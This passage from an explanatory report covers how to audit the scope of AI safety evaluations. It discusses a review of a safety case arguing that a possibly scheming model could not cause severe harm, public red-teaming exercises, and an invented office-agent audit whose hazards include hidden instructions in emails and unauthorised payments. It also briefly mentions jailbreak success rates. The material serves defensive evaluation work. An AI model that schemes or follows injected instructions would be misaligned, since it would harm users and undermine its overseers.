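The reviewers also noticed that the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the argument for it. Much of the text concerned harm through scheming, but a manager who read only the claim might think it also covered harm from people misusing the model.

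In one of the reviewers' pathways to harm, staff hand over more and more safety work to an AI system until nobody understands the work well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. This can happen without a misaligned model, and a test for scheming could not detect it because the model isn't hiding anything.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or published it as research. If it was research, several of the gaps matter less. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers did not see any internal safety analysis supporting the case, so some of what they found missing may exist in unpublished files.

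The review also had a narrow scope. Without an existing definition of severe harm, the team defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. That would exclude harm that affects many users one at a time. All six reviewers had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, and they expect most successful review teams to need similar skills.

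The team spent four person-months on the review, but it examined the logic and the test results as well as the scope. Many of the doubts the team later developed were already in the notes from the first reading, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A developer that wants only its scope checked could probably get most of the benefit from a few experienced readers in a week.

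### Public red teaming and a second score

Public red teaming recruits testers from outside the industry. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024.

The first exercise, run with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models fail in set scenarios: a meal planner that might give harmful food advice, a travel adviser that might make factual errors, and a film guide that might reveal spoilers. The organisers had brought in a wider group of testers but had not expanded the list of harms. A nurse could have tested whether the meal planner would harm someone with an eating disorder, but she would have had no scenario for testing harms to lonely users.

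For the second exercise, the organisers invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference. They again supplied the risk categories, six this time, but also asked the testers how useful the categories were. That question lets testers report a harm that doesn't fit. However, choosing people by their scores on the earlier scenarios may have excluded some of those with unusual concerns.

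The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for bias in nine countries and languages, and its data helped build new tests. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of all three exercises but give few results, so it is hard to tell whether a more varied group found more kinds of harm.

A developer could check the scope of its evaluation by splitting testing time in half. Testers would spend the first half on set categories and the second on whatever worries them, and would record every problem that fits no category. Reversing the order would reduce the influence of the developer's list, though beginners might find it harder to start.

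Gaikwad proposes scoring the two activities separately. One score would measure how efficiently testers search a known list of harms, and the other how quickly they find categories that nobody had listed. These invented results show why a single score can mislead:

| | Automated attacker | Local testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 10,000 | 600 |
| Failures in known categories | 400 | 18 |
| New harm categories | 0 | 2 |

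A company that judged testers only by the number of failures they found would dismiss local testers who found few. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, uses only this measure when it compares an automated system with outside bug hunters on safeguards against biological weapons.

Gaikwad's best precedent comes from cryptography. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. Decades of improvements in automated code-breaking had not produced this kind of attack, because it does not depend on a mathematical weakness.

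A tester could easily inflate the second score by dividing fraud into invoice, romance and charity fraud and claiming three discoveries. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore count a category as new only if it involves a mechanism or a kind of victim that the list lacks. The score is likely to fall as the list improves, so a low score could mean either a good list or unimaginative testers. Gaikwad has not yet tried the score on real teams.

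### Regular checks against incidents

In an incident check, evaluators take a set of real failures and ask whether each harm was on their list, whether they tested for it, and whether the test would have caught it. They need to change the scope if the harm wasn't on the list, and improve the test if it would have missed the harm.

Auditors can look for failures that another company has reported. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic published its findings nine days after the disclosure and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Regular checks might have found the earliest incident months sooner.

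Public databases over-represent harms that reach the English-language news, so evaluators should also read their own test records and customer complaints. A random sample of complaints is better than the ones staff remember. As with test prompts, about 300 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a harm that accounts for 1% of complaints. At two minutes each, reading them takes ten hours. This sample will still miss people who never complain, so it would help to interview a few customers who have stopped using the product.

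Gaikwad sees some evidence that developers learn from reported failures. In a 2023 study, prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, while about 9% of the non-English prompts in Gaikwad's test led to unsafe answers. The studies used different models and prompts, so the drop may have other causes. Gaikwad also warns that a company can fix reported failures faster without reaching anyone new. If Yoruba speakers have no practical way to report a harm, fixing reported harms in a day instead of a month makes no difference to them.

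### Standing outside challengers

After the Covid-19 pandemic, Hallett recommended that the UK's governments bring in red teams from outside the civil service to attack plans and advice, as other red teams attack software. Their independence should give them a fresh view and let them ask awkward questions without fear for their careers. Hallett wants the teams to include both subject experts and non-experts who are good at critical thinking.

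The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* say that officials should consider several versions of each risk, ways to prevent it, how it might combine with other risks, its long-term effects, and its effects on vulnerable people. An AI evaluator could use almost the same list.

Hallett's case for red teams relies mostly on witnesses and on military and government guidance, with no controlled comparison. In the most vivid example, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. Hunt refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for such decisions. Hallett credits the fresh perspective Hunt had as a non-expert. But Hunt was also the minister in charge, and officials could have ignored an outsider who raised the same objection.

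Expert groups challenged the UK's national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, but all three still lacked a pandemic-scale coronavirus scenario. Some of these groups had narrow remits. Members of the behavioural science group had little say in what they examined, so they had no obvious way to raise a missing subject.

Ministers agreed that red teams are effective but did not commit to bringing them in from outside, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In mid-2025 the UK Government planned a pilot for that autumn and a broader service by autumn 2026, which departments could call on case by case. This could repeat the old problem, because a department is unlikely to ask for help with a risk it hasn't noticed. The government has also set up expert panels to challenge the assumptions in its national risk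 assessment, including one on vulnerable people, a subject earlier assessments had covered poorly.

*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, written by a member of the company, describes an internal team that looks for holes in the company's evaluations and safeguards. Such a team knows the systems well, but its members work for the company whose assumptions they are supposed to question.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that questions remain about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

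Better access lets evaluators check a company's work, but it won't necessarily widen the scope. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, and the consulting firm Accenture. If each examines only the subject Anthropic hired it to study, fraud or emotional dependence could still go unexamined. A challenger therefore needs the right to choose some of its own subjects, a budget to study them, permission to publish, and a deadline by which the company must reply.

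### An audit of an office agent

An invented example shows how the methods could work together. A company sells an AI agent that answers email, books appointments, sends invoices and pays suppliers for small businesses. Five security engineers tested it in English for two weeks against 15 hazards, including data theft, unauthorised payments and hidden instructions in emails, and the agent passed every test.

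The company first has two teams write separate lists of possible harms. It doesn't show them the engineers' scope statement, because they might then start from the same categories. One team consists of four other engineers, and the other consists of a bookkeeper, a receptionist, an employment lawyer and a fraud investigator.

| Step | Person-days | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate lists | 10 | The engineers list 24 hazards and the mixed team 20, with 8 shared |
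| Scope statement | 1 | The engineers realise that they tested the agent without the long-term memory that customers get |
| Outside review of scope | 5 | Nobody has defined a "serious loss" or tested a swindler's email together with a mistake by the agent |
| Public red teaming | 35 | Business owners in three languages find 40 failures in known categories and one new category |
| Incident and complaint check | 3 | Four of 300 complaints come from employees whom the agent messages throughout the night |
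| Outside challenger | 4 per quarter | The challenger chooses to study customers with dementia |

The lists contain 36 different hazards, including the original 15, and the overlap suggests a total of about 60. One of the receptionist's entries is a violent former partner who learns when a customer's next appointment is by asking politely. The engineers' tests for data theft covered only attackers who used technical tricks. Whoever matches the lists must decide whether the receptionist's entry is the same hazard as the engineers' "data leak". If it is, the overlap rises to nine and the estimated total falls to about 53, but the company still has no test for the case the receptionist described.

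The public exercise and the complaints each add one hazard, bringing the company's total to 38, of which 23 are new to its evaluation. It can't test all of the new ones, so it adds tests for the six with the worst consequences, including the one involving a former partner. It passes four kinds of payment fraud to its payment provider, which agrees in writing to cover them. The other 13 go into the scope statement as declared exclusions, each with a reason and a date for reconsidering it.

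The first round takes 58 person-days, 35 of them for public red teaming. A smaller company could skip the red teaming and do the lists, the statement and the complaint check in 14 person-days. Smaller companies whose customers speak languages that their staff don't would lose the most by skipping it.

### Dilution, ritual and the auditors' blind spots

An audit takes time away from testing. If the company had 200 person-days for the whole evaluation, the full audit would use 29% of them and the short one 7%. The full audit could easily be a poor use of time for a team working on one catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, where a missed weakness might lead to thousands of deaths. That team could write a one-page statement that it covers only that harm and leave the rest to colleagues. For a product with many uses, the short audit seems well worth the time. Listing a hazard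 does not oblige anyone to test for it, so a company can list many hazards and still concentrate on a few.

A more serious worry is that companies will fill in scope statements without thinking about them. Most risk sections in the model cards on Hugging Face were blank templates. Even a deliberate, public exclusion can go unchallenged for years. Gaikwad describes how the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. The written rule was meant as protection, but for sixteen years researchers learned about doses and side effects mainly from men. The agency's 1993 guideline then set a standing expectation that trials would include women.

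An expiry date for each exclusion would help, because somebody would have to defend the exclusion again in public. Companies could also test the statement on its readers by giving it to ten managers, asking which harms the evaluation did not cover, and rewriting it if most of them couldn't answer.

Auditors will also miss things, as Barrett and colleagues' single-incident definition suggests. An audit is still useful if the auditors miss different things than the evaluators did, which is a good reason to choose auditors from another profession and another employer.

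A developer can also measure how well its auditors notice gaps. It could remove ten known harm categories from an evaluation, much as the psychologists removed branches from the fault tree, and count how many the auditors ask about. If they notice only six, the developer should expect them to miss real omissions too. A perfect score would be less informative, because the auditors may do much worse at noticing a harm that nobody has identified yet.
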